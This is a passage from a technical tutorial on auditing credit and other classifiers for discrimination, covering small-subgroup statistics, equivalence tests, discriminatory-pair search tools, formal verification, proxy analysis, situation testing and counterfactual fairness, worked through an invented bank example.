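A subgroup can be too small to fail the test even if the bank refuses every member. Suppose the bank refuses 90% of all applicants and all n members of a subgroup. Under the default assumption, the probability that the subgroup's true approval rate is above 10% is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. The 95% interval excludes zero only if this probability is below 2.5%, which requires at least 35 people. Finding a moderate gap takes far more.

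The method applies the same 5% level to each subgroup, so a search through many subgroups still needs a correction. It also tests only whether the gap is zero, so with a million people in each group, a gap of 0.2 points would count as a violation. The bank still has to decide how large a gap matters, although Ferrara and colleagues present their test as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds.

### Borrowing strength from related subgroups

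Data on similar people can make the estimate for a small subgroup more stable. Suppose the bank approved two of 20 applicants who were Hispanic women over 60, or 10%, while related subgroups, such as Hispanic women in their fifties and white women over 60, had an average approval rate of 20%. A hierarchical model assumes that the subgroups' true rates are scattered around a common average, and it moves each measured rate towards that average. It bases the size of the adjustment on how much the subgroups differ.

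If the average gets the weight of 40 applicants, the estimate for these women is (2 + 8)/(20 + 40), or 16.7%. If 2,000 of them had applied and the bank had approved 200, the estimate would be (200 + 8)/(2,000 + 40), or 10.2%. The average changes the estimate much less when a subgroup has plenty of data.

The model assumes that the subgroup resembles related groups, which may be wrong when discrimination is intersectional. If the bank really approves only 10% of these women, the first estimate understates a ten-point gap by two-thirds.

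Ferrara and colleagues tried a related method that takes its starting assumption from the training records. With the strongest version, the interval for the two girls narrowed from between −19.0 and +48.8 points to between −19.5 and 0.0. Nearly all of that precision came from the training records. A tester who borrows data this way should report the interval with and without the borrowed data, so readers can see how much the assumption contributes.

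### The certification boundary

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, which introduced the significant excess, treats a gap as certified when its confidence interval excludes zero. In an experiment on artificial data, the classifier gave a favourable prediction to 85% of the qualified people in a large reference group and to 70% of those in several small groups. This 15-point gap was certified in 9% of cases when a small group had about five qualified people, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120.

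This agrees with the earlier formula, which gives 73 people for 80% power when the comparison group is very large. No single minimum size applies to every test, because the size required depends on the gap, the rates and the number of people in both groups.

The paper also introduces SAFER, a training method that mostly leaves gaps below the boundary alone, because a classifier can learn to remove chance gaps in its training data without becoming fairer to new people. In artificial subgroups with five to eight qualified people each, a standard fairness penalty reduced the average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data. SAFER reduced it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data, with predictions of similar quality.

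However, as the paper acknowledges, SAFER also withholds most of its correction when a real gap is too small to certify. On German credit records, an ordinary classifier averaged only 0.3 certified gaps across about 31 subgroups. The test set held just 500 people, so this is weak evidence that the classifier was fair. The paper recommends calling such subgroups unresolved.

### The dilemma of small groups

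Leaving out small groups can hide serious harm, but reporting every measured gap makes the real ones hard to tell from false alarms. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) show in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* how quickly the number of subgroups grows. Three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 subgroups, even without age.

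They object to the weighting by size that Kearns and colleagues use, because the small groups it holds to a lower standard often include the people most in need of protection. The weighting can also reward a company for not collecting data. Suppose a classifier is right for 85% of people overall but for only 15% of a subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes a limit of 0.01. If the company collects more data and the share rises to 20%, the score becomes 0.14 and the same classifier fails. (The paper prints 0.014, but the argument is unaffected.)

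Their alternative is to require a minimum standard for every group and choose who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the bank must approve at least 70% of the people in each subgroup who would repay. For a given subgroup, the "optimist" presumes the bank meets this standard, and fails the bank only if the measured approval rate plus 1.64 standard errors is below 70%. The "pessimist" presumes the bank does not meet it, and passes the bank only if the measured rate minus 1.64 standard errors is above 70%.

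In a subgroup of 25 creditworthy people, an approval rate of 60% gives a range from 44% to 76%, and the top of that range is high enough for the bank to pass the optimistic test. A rate of 80% gives a range from 67% to 93%, and the bottom of that range is low enough for the bank to fail the pessimistic test. When a subgroup is small, the bank therefore tends to pass the optimistic test and fail the pessimistic one. The pessimistic test gives the bank a reason to collect more data, so it is the better choice when a wrong refusal does serious harm.

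The test needs a better formula for tiny groups, though. If the bank approves all five people in a subgroup, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bank passes. An exact calculation puts the lower limit for the approval rate at only 55%.

Some subgroups have too few people for any statistical method to help. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests collecting more data, combining related groups, or adopting policies that do not depend on statistical significance. When someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, it recommends examining which inputs the decision procedure uses, how a protected attribute could affect them, and what documents show about actual practice. For the bank, a rule that deducts points for a foreign diploma is worth investigating even if only 12 applicants have one.

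### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose the bank approves 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women. It tests the five-point gap and reports no significant difference between the sexes. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −5.5 to 15.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for women to a large advantage for men. A claim that a police algorithm shows no significant bias likewise means very little without the interval or the sample size.

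An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no gap and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is too large, and the bank has to show that it is not. The tester works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance before seeing the data, such as five points in either direction.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap. Its two ends correspond to two separate tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.
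3. Accept the groups as equal enough only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

If the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, the gap is too large. Otherwise the result is unresolved. Four invented results show how the two kinds of test differ:

| Men approved | Women approved | 90% interval for the gap | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 15 of 100 | −3.8 to 13.8 points | No significant gap | Unresolved |
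| 400 of 2,000 | 380 of 2,000 | −1.1 to 3.1 points | No significant gap | Equal enough |
| 2,000 of 10,000 | 1,800 of 10,000 | 1.1 to 2.9 points | Significant gap | Equal enough |
| 400 of 2,000 | 240 of 2,000 | 6.1 to 9.9 points | Significant gap | Too large |

The significance test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the second is good evidence of near equality. In the third row, it detects a real but small gap that the bank had decided in advance to tolerate.

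Passing an equivalence test takes a lot of data. If both true approval rates are 20% and the tolerance is five points, the bank needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true rates are 20% and 18%, it needs about 2,100 per group, because the gap is closer to the tolerance.

The bank does not need a Bonferroni correction to claim that all 880 subgroups are within the tolerance. It can make the claim only if every subgroup passes, and a subgroup with too large a gap has at most a 5% chance of passing. But even if every true gap is zero, the bank needs about 3,600 people in each group for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that all 880 tests will pass.

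## Testing with pairs that differ only in a protected attribute

It is easy to run one pair test but harder to find applications that get a different decision when only a protected attribute changes. Most tools in the fairness testing literature search for such applications.

### One pair test

Suppose the bank's classifier computes a score from income, savings and the amount requested, all in thousands of pounds:

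score = 0.2 × income + 0.1 × savings − 0.02 × amount − 7.8

It adds 0.4 if the applicant is a man, and approves anyone whose score is above zero.

A woman earns £31,000, has £16,000 in savings and asks for £10,000. Her score is 6.2 + 1.6 − 0.2 − 7.8 = −0.2, so the classifier refuses her. The tester changes only the sex, to male, and runs the application again. The score is now 0.2, and the classifier approves the application. The two applications are a discriminatory pair, which the tester can identify from the two decisions without knowing the formula.

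For most applications, changing the sex on the form would not have changed the decision. If the savings and loan stay the same, the classifier approves a woman earning £60,000 and refuses one earning £15,000, whichever sex is on the form.

### Why random sampling finds few pairs

Changing the applicant's sex changes the decision only when a woman's score is above −0.4 and no higher than zero. For any given savings and loan amounts, those scores correspond to a band of incomes £2,000 wide. If a generator draws incomes evenly between £0 and £100,000, about 2% of its applications fall in the band. A set of 100 random applications would have a 13% chance of containing none from the band, and collecting 10,000 discriminatory inputs would take about 500,000 applications.

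In *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) tested six trained classifiers that predicted income from US census data. Changing only gender altered the prediction for between 0.18% and 8.34% of random inputs.

Random sampling is still a good way to estimate that percentage, but it is a slow way to collect the discriminatory inputs that developers want for locating the fault and retraining the classifier. Udeshi and colleagues added some of these inputs to the training data, which reduced the estimated share of discriminatory inputs by 43% on average.

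### Aequitas: searching around a known pair

Their tool, Aequitas, relies on the fact that a small change to an input usually changes a classifier's output only slightly. The neighbours of a discriminatory input are therefore likely to be discriminatory too. The global search looks for a first example:

1. Generate an application at random.
2. Run it with every combination of protected attributes.
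3. Keep it if any two of the decisions differ.

The local search then starts from each application it kept:

1. Choose an ordinary input, such as savings, and raise or lower it by one unit.
2. Run the new application with every combination of protected attributes, and record it if the decisions differ.
3. Make the next change to this new application, whether or not it was discriminatory.

Raising the loan for the woman above to £11,000 gives scores of −0.22 and 0.18, another discriminatory pair. Raising her income by £2,000 instead gives 0.2 and 0.6. The classifier then approves both versions, so the search has left the band.

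The simplest version of Aequitas chooses the input and the direction at random. The semi-directed version learns which direction works for each input, so if raising savings keeps producing discriminatory pairs, it raises savings more often. The fully directed version also learns which inputs are worth changing. The experiments adjusted the probabilities of these choices by only 0.001 at a time, because a large adjustment could lock the search into one region.

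This is the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory for four of the six classifiers:

| Classifier | Random sampling | Local search, random steps | Local search, fully directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 39.4% | 70.3% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.3% | 35.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.18% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

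Directed search always helped, but on the last classifier almost 99% of its inputs still found nothing.

### What later tools changed

Most later tools kept the two phases. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a common pattern in which a tool picks starting applications, searches widely from them and then searches around whatever it finds.

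SG, short for Symbolic Generation, first builds a decision tree that imitates the classifier. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income above £30,000 and savings below £5,000". SG reverses a condition and uses a solver to find an application that fits the new list, so the search reaches an unexplored part of the tree. This technique is called symbolic execution. ExpGA instead uses a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters promising applications and keeps the best results.

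Ma and colleagues chose better applications for testing tools to start from. They trained a second classifier on the same records with the protected attributes altered, for example with men and women swapped. When the two classifiers disagreed about a person, the researchers checked that person for discrimination. Starting four existing tools from these people raised the average number of discriminatory inputs found from 1,803 to 3,038.

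### A gradient search, step by step

ADF, a tool for neural networks, uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Suppose the bank turns its score into an approval probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and approves when this is above 50%. The decisions stay the same, but ADF can now use the gradient of the probability.

The global phase looks for changes that widen the difference between the two versions of an application. Take a woman with an income of £25,000 and savings of £10,000 who asks for £10,000. Her approval probability is 11.9%, and a man's would be 16.8%, so the classifier refuses both. To keep the example short, let the search change only income and savings. The difference between the two probabilities grows at a rate of

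weight × (p_man(1 − p_man) − p_woman(1 − p_woman)),

where the weight is 0.2 for income and 0.1 for savings. That is about 0.7 percentage points per extra £1,000 of income and 0.35 points per extra £1,000 of savings. Both rates are positive, so the search raises both inputs. After six steps of £1,000 each, the income is £31,000, the savings are £16,000 and the probabilities are 45% and 55%. The search has arrived at the pair from the start of this section.

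The local phase instead changes the inputs with the smallest gradients, so that the outputs hardly change and the pair stays discriminatory. In this example it changes the loan amount, which has a tenth of the effect of income. Every whole-thousand amount from £1,000 to £19,000 gives a discriminatory pair, so the local phase turns one pair into 19.

EIDIG speeds up ADF by calculating fewer gradients and by carrying part of each global step into the next. NeuronFair uses the activity of individual neurons to guide the search. To test a neural network, all three methods need access to its internals, which an outside tester rarely has.

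### Imitating real records

A search that moves each input separately can easily produce an applicant unlike anyone in the data. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, give the example of a loan to a 10-year-old. Their tool, LIMI, starts with a generative network trained to turn random lists of numbers into realistic records. It then works as follows:

1. Generate a million artificial applicants and record the classifier's decisions.
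2. Find a flat boundary that roughly separates the approvals from the refusals, using the lists of numbers instead of the applicants' attributes.
3. Move each list straight to the boundary, and also try a point slightly to either side of it.
4. Turn these lists back into applicants, change the protected attribute and compare the decisions.

A pair near the classifier's decision boundary is more likely to get different decisions, and LIMI's generative network keeps the applicants fairly realistic. LIMI scored above 80% on a measure of how closely the generated inputs matched the real data, and averaged about 20% better than the earlier tools. It needs no access to the classifier's internals.

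### CausalFT

CausalFT, the framework in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, adds to other generators. It relies on the fact that a protected attribute often matters only in combination with another feature. In one network trained on census data, for example, the effect of age depended heavily on marital status but much less on education.

1. **Build a causal graph.** A method called LiNGAM estimates from the training records which attributes affect which others. CausalFT keeps the ordinary inputs that the protected attribute affects directly and that lead on to the outcome.
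2. **Choose a companion.** For each of these inputs, CausalFT estimates how the outcome's probability differs between setting the protected attribute and setting that input. It averages the differences over the possible values, multiplies by the strength of the causal link and takes the median of 20 repeats. The input with the highest result becomes the companion. For race in law school data, this was the admission test score, with 4.75 against 2.29 for the runner-up.
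3. **Search with a looser definition.** The two applications may now differ in the protected attribute, the companion or both. The generator changes only the other inputs.
4. **Repair the pairs.** If a pair differs in the companion, CausalFT searches the held-back real records for a proper partner. The partner must match one of the applications in everything except the protected attribute and get a different decision. If there is no such record, the application counts as a failure.

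Suppose the companion for sex is income. The search starts with a woman earning £28,000 and a man earning £34,000. Both have no savings and ask for a £10,000 loan, and the classifier refuses both. The search then raises each applicant's savings to £22,000. The classifier now approves only the man, but his higher income could be the reason. So CausalFT looks for a real application from a man with £28,000 in income, £22,000 in savings and the same loan request. His score would be 0.2 against the woman's −0.2, so if there is such an application, the two are a discriminatory pair.

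The evaluation used eight datasets, four classifiers and six generators. It ran each test ten times, with a limit of 10,000 different inputs. Adding CausalFT improved the result in 93% of comparisons (1,209 of 1,296) and took at most about 270 extra seconds. Choosing the companion by correlation instead of causation did significantly worse in 64% of comparisons and about the same in most of the rest.

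Only a third of the comparisons behind the 93% figure counted discriminatory inputs. The rest measured group gaps among the generated inputs, and since a search chose those inputs, their gaps are not estimates of the gaps between real people. The gains in discriminatory inputs were fairly modest. One of the largest was on Dutch census data, where NeuronFair's count rose from 3,020 to 3,440.

The next table compares these results with earlier ones from Xiao and colleagues. Both studies tested six-layer neural networks on US census data with gender as the protected attribute. Xiao and colleagues stopped each tool after an hour or, for most tools, after about a million inputs.

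| Generator | Discriminatory inputs within an hour (2023) | Per 10,000 inputs (2025) | Per 10,000 inputs, with CausalFT (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 3,484 | not tested | not tested |
| SG | 1,806 | 2,410 | 2,620 |
| ADF | 11,540 | 2,910 | 3,010 |
| EIDIG | 12,503 | 3,330 | 3,160 |
| NeuronFair | 12,791 | 3,510 | 3,650 |
| ExpGA | 40,877 | 2,660 | 2,740 |
| LIMI | 86,065 | not tested | not tested |

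CausalFT made EIDIG slightly worse here and also made ExpGA worse on a five-layer network. ExpGA found three times as many discriminatory inputs as NeuronFair in the timed test, but about a quarter fewer when each could generate 10,000 inputs. ExpGA's speed probably explains the reversal, although the networks were not identical. Rankings based on an hour of unlimited queries are therefore not useful to a tester who can query the bank's classifier only a few thousand times.

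### How test conditions change the ranking

The classifier's training also matters. Du and Chen found that 41 of the 53 papers they reviewed tested generators under only one assumption about each of three conditions: the network's training settings, bias in the selection of records and bias in their labels. Most papers assumed good settings and clean data.

*Contexts Matter* tested Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets with a budget of 1,000 inputs. It started with an ideal case, with tuned settings and both kinds of bias removed. It then varied one condition at a time, with ten versions of each and 30 runs per test, for a total of 10,800 cases.

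Poor training settings usually made discriminatory inputs harder to find. Results were better than in the ideal case in only 15 of 36 combinations of dataset and generator. Biased data usually made these inputs easier to find, with selection bias improving the results in 22 combinations and label bias in 23.

The ranking of the tools can also change when labels are biased. On German credit records, EIDIG had the best average rank for the share of discriminatory inputs in the ideal case, at 2.2, with ADF at 2.6 and Aequitas at 2.8. With biased labels, EIDIG came last at 2.8 and the other two tied at 2.2. The bank's records are unlikely to be free of bias, so a tool that ranked first on a cleaned benchmark may not be the best one for its classifier, and running two or three generators is an easy precaution.

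### What the counts mean

A classifier could produce ten thousand discriminatory pairs without ever having treated a real applicant unfairly. The gradient search found 19 pairs for the bank, but all of them involved the same invented woman asking for different amounts. The pairs have a single cause, and there may never have been a real applicant like her.

A search concentrates on the places where it has already found failures, so its success rate is much higher than the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory. In the 2018 experiment, 70% of the inputs from the fully directed search were discriminatory for the classifier designed to be fair. The estimate for all possible inputs, based on random sampling, was 3.86%.

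The counts may also include repeats. Udeshi and colleagues give the number of possible inputs as about a million, and 3.86% of a million is 38,600. Their directed search reported about 251,000 discriminatory inputs for this classifier, so it must have counted many of them more than once or included inputs outside the permitted values.

Even the 3.86% is a share of possible inputs, not of people. Only 2% of evenly spread incomes fall in the bank's band, but among real applicants with £16,000 in savings who want £10,000, the share could be higher. If half of them earn between £30,000 and £35,000, spread evenly, then 20% of them are in the band. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the share among random inputs and among real records separately.

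To estimate how many people the discrimination affects, the tester should calculate the causal discrimination score on a random sample of real applications. With 1,000 applications and a score of 3%, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The search can then supply more examples for the developers.

A tester without suitable records can use a simulated population, provided they state how it was made. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, generated 30,000 applicants for a small hiring program from stated distributions of ethnicity, college rank and experience. Changing an applicant's ethnicity, and adjusting the college rank to match, changed the decision for 2,250 of them, a rate of 7.5% that applies only to that simulated population.

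Their tool, Remi, also groups the pairs into rules, which are easier for a developer to use than thousands of separate pairs. One rule covered 301 of the 2,250 cases, all with a college rank between about 15 and 17 and 12 to 15 years of experience. In total, 97 rules covered 98% of the cases.

Testing real records is not enough if the measure is misleading. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) present a tool that trains its own network on a dataset and tests it on held-out records. The tool flagged 96% of 500 people in census data and all 200 people in German credit data. They write that the census network changes its prediction for nearly everyone when the protected attributes change, but their formula does not measure this.

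The tool averages a person's predicted probability over all values of the protected attributes, then calculates the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty. It flags anyone whose score is above 0.1 bits, which means anyone whose average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7%. If the network gives someone a 50% chance whatever their age or sex, that person gets the maximum score of one bit, even though the protected attributes have no effect on the prediction. On the German data, only 3.5% of people had a lowest probability at most four-fifths of their highest. For most of the others, the score probably reflects uncertain predictions from a network that was right only 68.5% of the time.

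### Applicants who could not exist

Limiting each input to sensible values rules out test cases such as a 10-year-old borrower, but not impossible combinations of values. In census data, changing only a husband's sex produces a female husband. Akash and colleagues therefore also change "husband" to "wife".

Dahal and colleagues (2026), in *TabChange*, point out that even tools designed to generate natural inputs create the second half of the pair by switching only the protected attribute. LIMI does this, and Xiao and colleagues justified it by noting that the protected attributes correlated only weakly with the other inputs, with averages of 0.05 to 0.10 across their four datasets. But a low average can hide one very strong correlation, such as the one between sex and "husband".

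TabChange first measures how much information the protected attribute carries about each of the other inputs. If the links are weak, it switches only the attribute. If they are strong, a network compresses the application into a short code. A second network learns to predict the protected attribute from this code, and training continues until it can no longer do so reliably. A decoder then rebuilds the application from the code and the new value of the attribute, adjusting the related inputs.

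Dahal and colleagues compared TabChange with two other generative methods on seven datasets. They counted how often each method produced an application that was natural and closer to the original than the other methods' versions. TabChange did best in 8 of the 11 tests that changed one attribute and in 3 of the 4 that changed several.

A more natural pair can be harder to interpret. If women in the records earn less and the tool lowers the income when it changes a man to a woman, the lower income alone might explain a refusal. The tester should list every input that changed and rerun the pair with only the protected attribute switched. If the decision still changes, the classifier is using that attribute; otherwise, someone has to judge whether the other changes were legitimate.

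Even a pair that includes an impossible applicant provides some evidence. If the bank's classifier approves a husband recorded as male and refuses the same applicant recorded as female, its calculation depends on sex. But the pair doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and the classifier may not treat realistic applicants differently by sex.

### Pairs that differ in two attributes

Most generators test one protected attribute at a time, as *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* notes in explaining its own choice to do so. Suppose the bank's classifier adds 0.4 for white applicants as well as 0.4 for men. A Hispanic woman's application has a score of −0.6:

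| Version of the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic woman | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Hispanic man | −0.2 | Refuse |
| White woman | −0.2 | Refuse |
| White man | 0.2 | Approve |

A classifier might deny a loan to a woman of color but approve a white man with the same finances. If it would still deny her after a change to only her sex or only her race, it passes both tests. The tester has to change both attributes together to find this pair.

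Testing sex and race separately would have found discrimination if the tester had started from the white man, since changing either attribute turns his approval into a refusal. In general, if two versions of an application get different decisions, the decision must change at some step as the tester switches the attributes one by one. A complete set of single changes therefore can't miss the discrimination entirely, as long as every version along the way is a valid input. But a test that starts from real applications may not include the white man. Even if it includes all four versions, separate tests flag only three of them and miss the Hispanic woman, who has the lowest score.

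Testing combinations of protected attributes takes more runs than testing each attribute separately. With two sexes, five racial groups and ten age bands, each application has 14 alternatives that differ in only one attribute and 99 that differ in at least one. Aequitas can run every combination, although its published experiments changed only gender.

### Proving that no pair exists

A search that finds no discriminatory pair may have missed one, however long it ran. Formal verification tries to prove that a stated region of inputs contains none.

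For the bank's original formula, algebra shows that changing the sex never changes the decision for anyone who earns at least £50,000 and asks for at most £50,000. The lowest score a woman in this region can have is 0.2 × 50 − 0.02 × 50 − 7.8 = 1.2, so the classifier approves every woman there. It also approves every man, because a man scores 0.4 higher than a woman with the same income and loan request. This one calculation covers every application in the region, but it proves nothing about people who earn less.

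In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) join two copies of a neural network so that both receive the same inputs except for one or more protected attributes. The combined network outputs 1 if the copies disagree and 0 if they agree. Their tool, PyFair, runs an input through the combined network, records the conditions that determined its path, and uses a solver to find an input that takes a different path.

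If the solver finds an input with an output of 1, the tester has a discriminatory pair. If PyFair checks every path and the output is always 0, no such pair exists in the region. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive, and the bank cannot present it as a proof. Proving that no pair exists also requires an exact translation of the network and the permitted inputs into the solver's language.

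The number of paths is the main obstacle. In the most common kind of network, each hidden unit is either off or passes on a weighted sum, so a network with 124 such units, the default size in FairLint-DL, has up to 2^124 (about 2 × 10^37) patterns of active units. The test needs two copies of that network. Many patterns are impossible, and a solver can rule out others in groups, but Huang and colleagues still found that the number of paths and the computation needed to solve them limited complete proofs.

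To reduce the work, Fairify splits the inputs into smaller regions and, in each region, removes the parts of the network that have no effect there. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* instead uses mixed-integer optimization, which either certifies the network or returns a discriminatory pair. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that verifiers often rely on approximations, such as calculating a range for each unit instead of its exact values. If those ranges are too wide, the verifier can fail to certify a network that has no discriminatory pairs.

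A failed attempt to prove a network fair can still be useful because it can reveal discriminatory pairs. PyFair found such pairs in some networks where Fairify had reported none under the settings used, and in networks that developers had retrained with ADF or EIDIG to make them fairer. *Correct-By-Construction* notes that verification alone does not make a network fairer.

The region also has to exclude impossible applicants and cover a useful range of real ones. If it includes applicants recorded as both female and a husband, a single impossible pair is enough to defeat the proof. The proof is easier for a region that covers only applicants very similar to one person, but it then applies to hardly anyone else. If the classifier never receives the applicant's race, the proof for race is trivial and, like a pair test, doesn't detect discrimination through proxies such as the district.

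## Testing a classifier that never sees the protected attribute

Many organizations leave race, sex and age out of a classifier's inputs and regard this as a safeguard. Such a classifier always passes a pair test, because the test changes none of its inputs, but proxies such as postcodes can still carry the missing information. The name of a girls' school reveals sex, and regular purchases from a halal butcher suggest religion.

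### How much the other inputs reveal

To measure this, the tester tries to predict the protected attribute from the inputs that the classifier does receive. The tester needs a sample of people whose attribute is known, which may take some work to obtain if the bank never recorded it. The steps are:

1. Split the sample into two halves.
2. Train a model on the first half to predict the attribute from the ordinary inputs.
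3. Run the model on the second half and count how many people in each group it identifies correctly.
4. Remove inputs and repeat, to find out which ones the prediction depends on.

Plain accuracy can be misleading here when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose the second half contains 800 green applicants and 200 purple ones, and that 80% of the green applicants but only 30% of the purple ones live in the north of the city, as in the earlier district example. Guessing "green" for northerners and "purple" for everyone else is right for 640 green and 140 purple applicants, or 78%. Guessing "green" for everyone is right for 80%, so the district appears useless as a predictor. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two groups' success rates, corrects for the difference in group size. It is (80% + 70%)/2 = 75% for the guess based on district and 50% for the guess that ignores it.

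Balanced accuracy also limits how large the group gap can be. Treat each approval as a guess that the applicant is green. The balanced accuracy of that guess is

(P(approve | green) + 1 − P(approve | purple))/2 = 0.5 + gap/2.

If nobody can predict race from the inputs with a balanced accuracy above 75%, no classifier that uses only those inputs can favour green applicants by more than 50 percentage points. If the best possible balanced accuracy is 52%, the gap cannot exceed four points, so the bank meets a five-point tolerance whatever formula it uses. However, the tester only knows how accurately one model predicted race, and a better model might be more accurate.

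A high figure does not show that the bank discriminates, since its classifier may receive the postcode and ignore it. A group test shows whether decisions differ between groups, and rerunning applications with other postcodes shows whether the postcode affects the decisions. The tester should also remove inputs in combination, because if the postcode and the school both reveal race, removing only one will hardly change the prediction.

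### Comparing an applicant with similar people

Situation testing compares a refused applicant with the most similar people inside and outside the applicant's group. Suppose the bank approves northerners who earn at least £28,000 and southerners who earn at least £33,000. It refuses a purple southerner who earns £30,000 and has £10,000 in savings. The tester thinks the district has no bearing on repayment, so the distance between two people is the difference in their incomes plus the difference in their savings, in thousands of pounds. With k = 4, the tester finds the four nearest purple applicants and the four nearest green ones:

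| Neighbour | Income | Savings | District | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | £30,000 | £11,000 | South | 1 | Refuse |
| Purple | £31,000 | £10,000 | South | 1 | Refuse |
| Purple | £29,000 | £9,000 | North | 2 | Approve |
| Purple | £32,000 | £10,000 | South | 2 | Refuse |
| Green | £30,000 | £9,000 | North | 1 | Approve |
| Green | £29,000 | £10,000 | North | 1 | Approve |
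| Green | £31,000 | £11,000 | North | 2 | Approve |
| Green | £32,000 | £10,000 | South | 2 | Refuse |

The bank approved one of the four purple neighbours and three of the four green ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. This looks like discrimination, although the bank never knew anyone's race.

Now suppose the bank objects that property in the south is harder to sell if a borrower defaults, and the tester agrees to add 10 to the distance between people from different districts. The nearest neighbours of both races are now southerners. If they all earn less than £33,000, the bank refused all eight of them and the difference is zero. Changing only the similarity measure has changed the test's result.

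Four neighbours are also too few to support a firm conclusion. In *From Laws to Algorithms*, Iritie and Lenders instead compare everyone within a set distance, which excludes people who are far away but would count as nearest because nobody is closer. They report a difference only if it is statistically significant, and their usual test requires at least five approvals and five refusals in each group. They also criticize an earlier version for looking only at neighbours from the favoured group. A 75% approval rate among green neighbours means little if purple neighbours have the same rate.

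An algorithm can choose the weights in the distance. The method that Iritie and Lenders build on compares people of the same race and sets the weights so that those with the same decision are close together and those with different decisions are far apart. If the postcode is related to decisions only through race, it gets a weight of zero. But this bank uses the district directly, so northerners and southerners of the same race often get different decisions. The algorithm would therefore give the district a positive weight, and the test would treat the different decisions as partly justified.

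### Changing everything that the attribute causes

A counterfactual test checks whether the bank would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of another race and everything that race affects had changed too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced this requirement as counterfactual fairness in 2017. The tester starts by drawing a causal graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second.

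Suppose the bank approves anyone with at least £12,000 in savings. Purple applicants have £8,000 on average and green applicants have £14,000. The tester believes that race causes this difference, for example through inheritance, and draws an arrow from race to savings and another from savings to the decision. The bank refuses a purple applicant who has £6,500. The test then has three steps:

1. Work out what race does not explain. This applicant has £1,500 less than the purple average.
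2. Change the applicant's race to green.
3. Recalculate the savings. They are now £14,000 − £1,500 = £12,500.

The bank would approve the recalculated application, so it fails the test.

However, the tester assumed that race changes everyone's savings by the same amount. If race instead multiplies everyone's savings by the same factor, that factor is 14,000/8,000 = 1.75, the applicant's recalculated savings are £11,375, and the bank passes. Both assumptions fit the two averages. Comparing how widely savings vary in each group might favour one assumption, but no data can show what this applicant would have saved as a green person. The bank also passes if the tester decides that differences in savings are a fair reason for different decisions, even when race causes them.

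Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the question itself. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), they argue that a causal graph treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and then produces social effects, but that many of those supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument about race a year earlier. If having less inherited wealth and living in certain districts are part of being purple, nobody can change a person's race while holding those things fixed, or treat them as separate effects of race.

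One reply, from Greiner and Rubin (2011), is to study perceived race. An experimenter cannot change a job applicant's race, but can change the employer's perception of it by changing the name on the CV. This is a good defence of pair tests on classifiers that receive race or a name. It does not help when the classifier receives neither, because the experimenter then has neither input to change.

Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of elements, such as neighbourhood, dialect and skin colour, and study the ones that can change. The bank's tester can rerun an application with a different district to see whether the classifier's output changes, but someone still has to argue that district is one of the elements of race.

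The tester could also drop the claim about the individual and compare two real people. The bank lends to a green applicant with £1,500 less than the green average, and refuses a purple applicant with £1,500 less than the purple average. This comparison doesn't require imagining that anyone changes race. Whether the two applicants deserve the same decision is a moral question, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably say it always was. Their objection is a strong reason not to report the £12,500 as a discovery about the applicant, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between groups.

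### Searching for the worst-treated similar person

Situation testing can only use people who happen to be in the records. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, search instead for the similar person whom the classifier treats worst, whether or not that person exists. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a distance that ignores differences connected with the protected attribute.
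2. Take a real person and change the inputs in small steps that make the classifier's prediction worse, with a penalty for moving far from the original by that distance.
3. Divide the loss after the search by the loss before it. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, given the true outcome.
4. Average this ratio over a sample of people and calculate a confidence interval.
5. Call the classifier unfair if the lower limit, which is the average minus 1.645 standard errors, is above 1.25.

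Suppose the average ratio for 400 applicants is 1.40, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√400 = 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.52. The test uses a one-sided lower limit, which is 1.30 here, high enough for the classifier to fail. With only 100 applicants, the standard error would be 0.12 and the lower limit 1.20, so the classifier would not fail with the same average.

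The threshold of 1.25 is the reciprocal of the four-fifths rule's 0.8. That rule compares groups' selection rates, so applying it to the loss for similar individuals is only an analogy.

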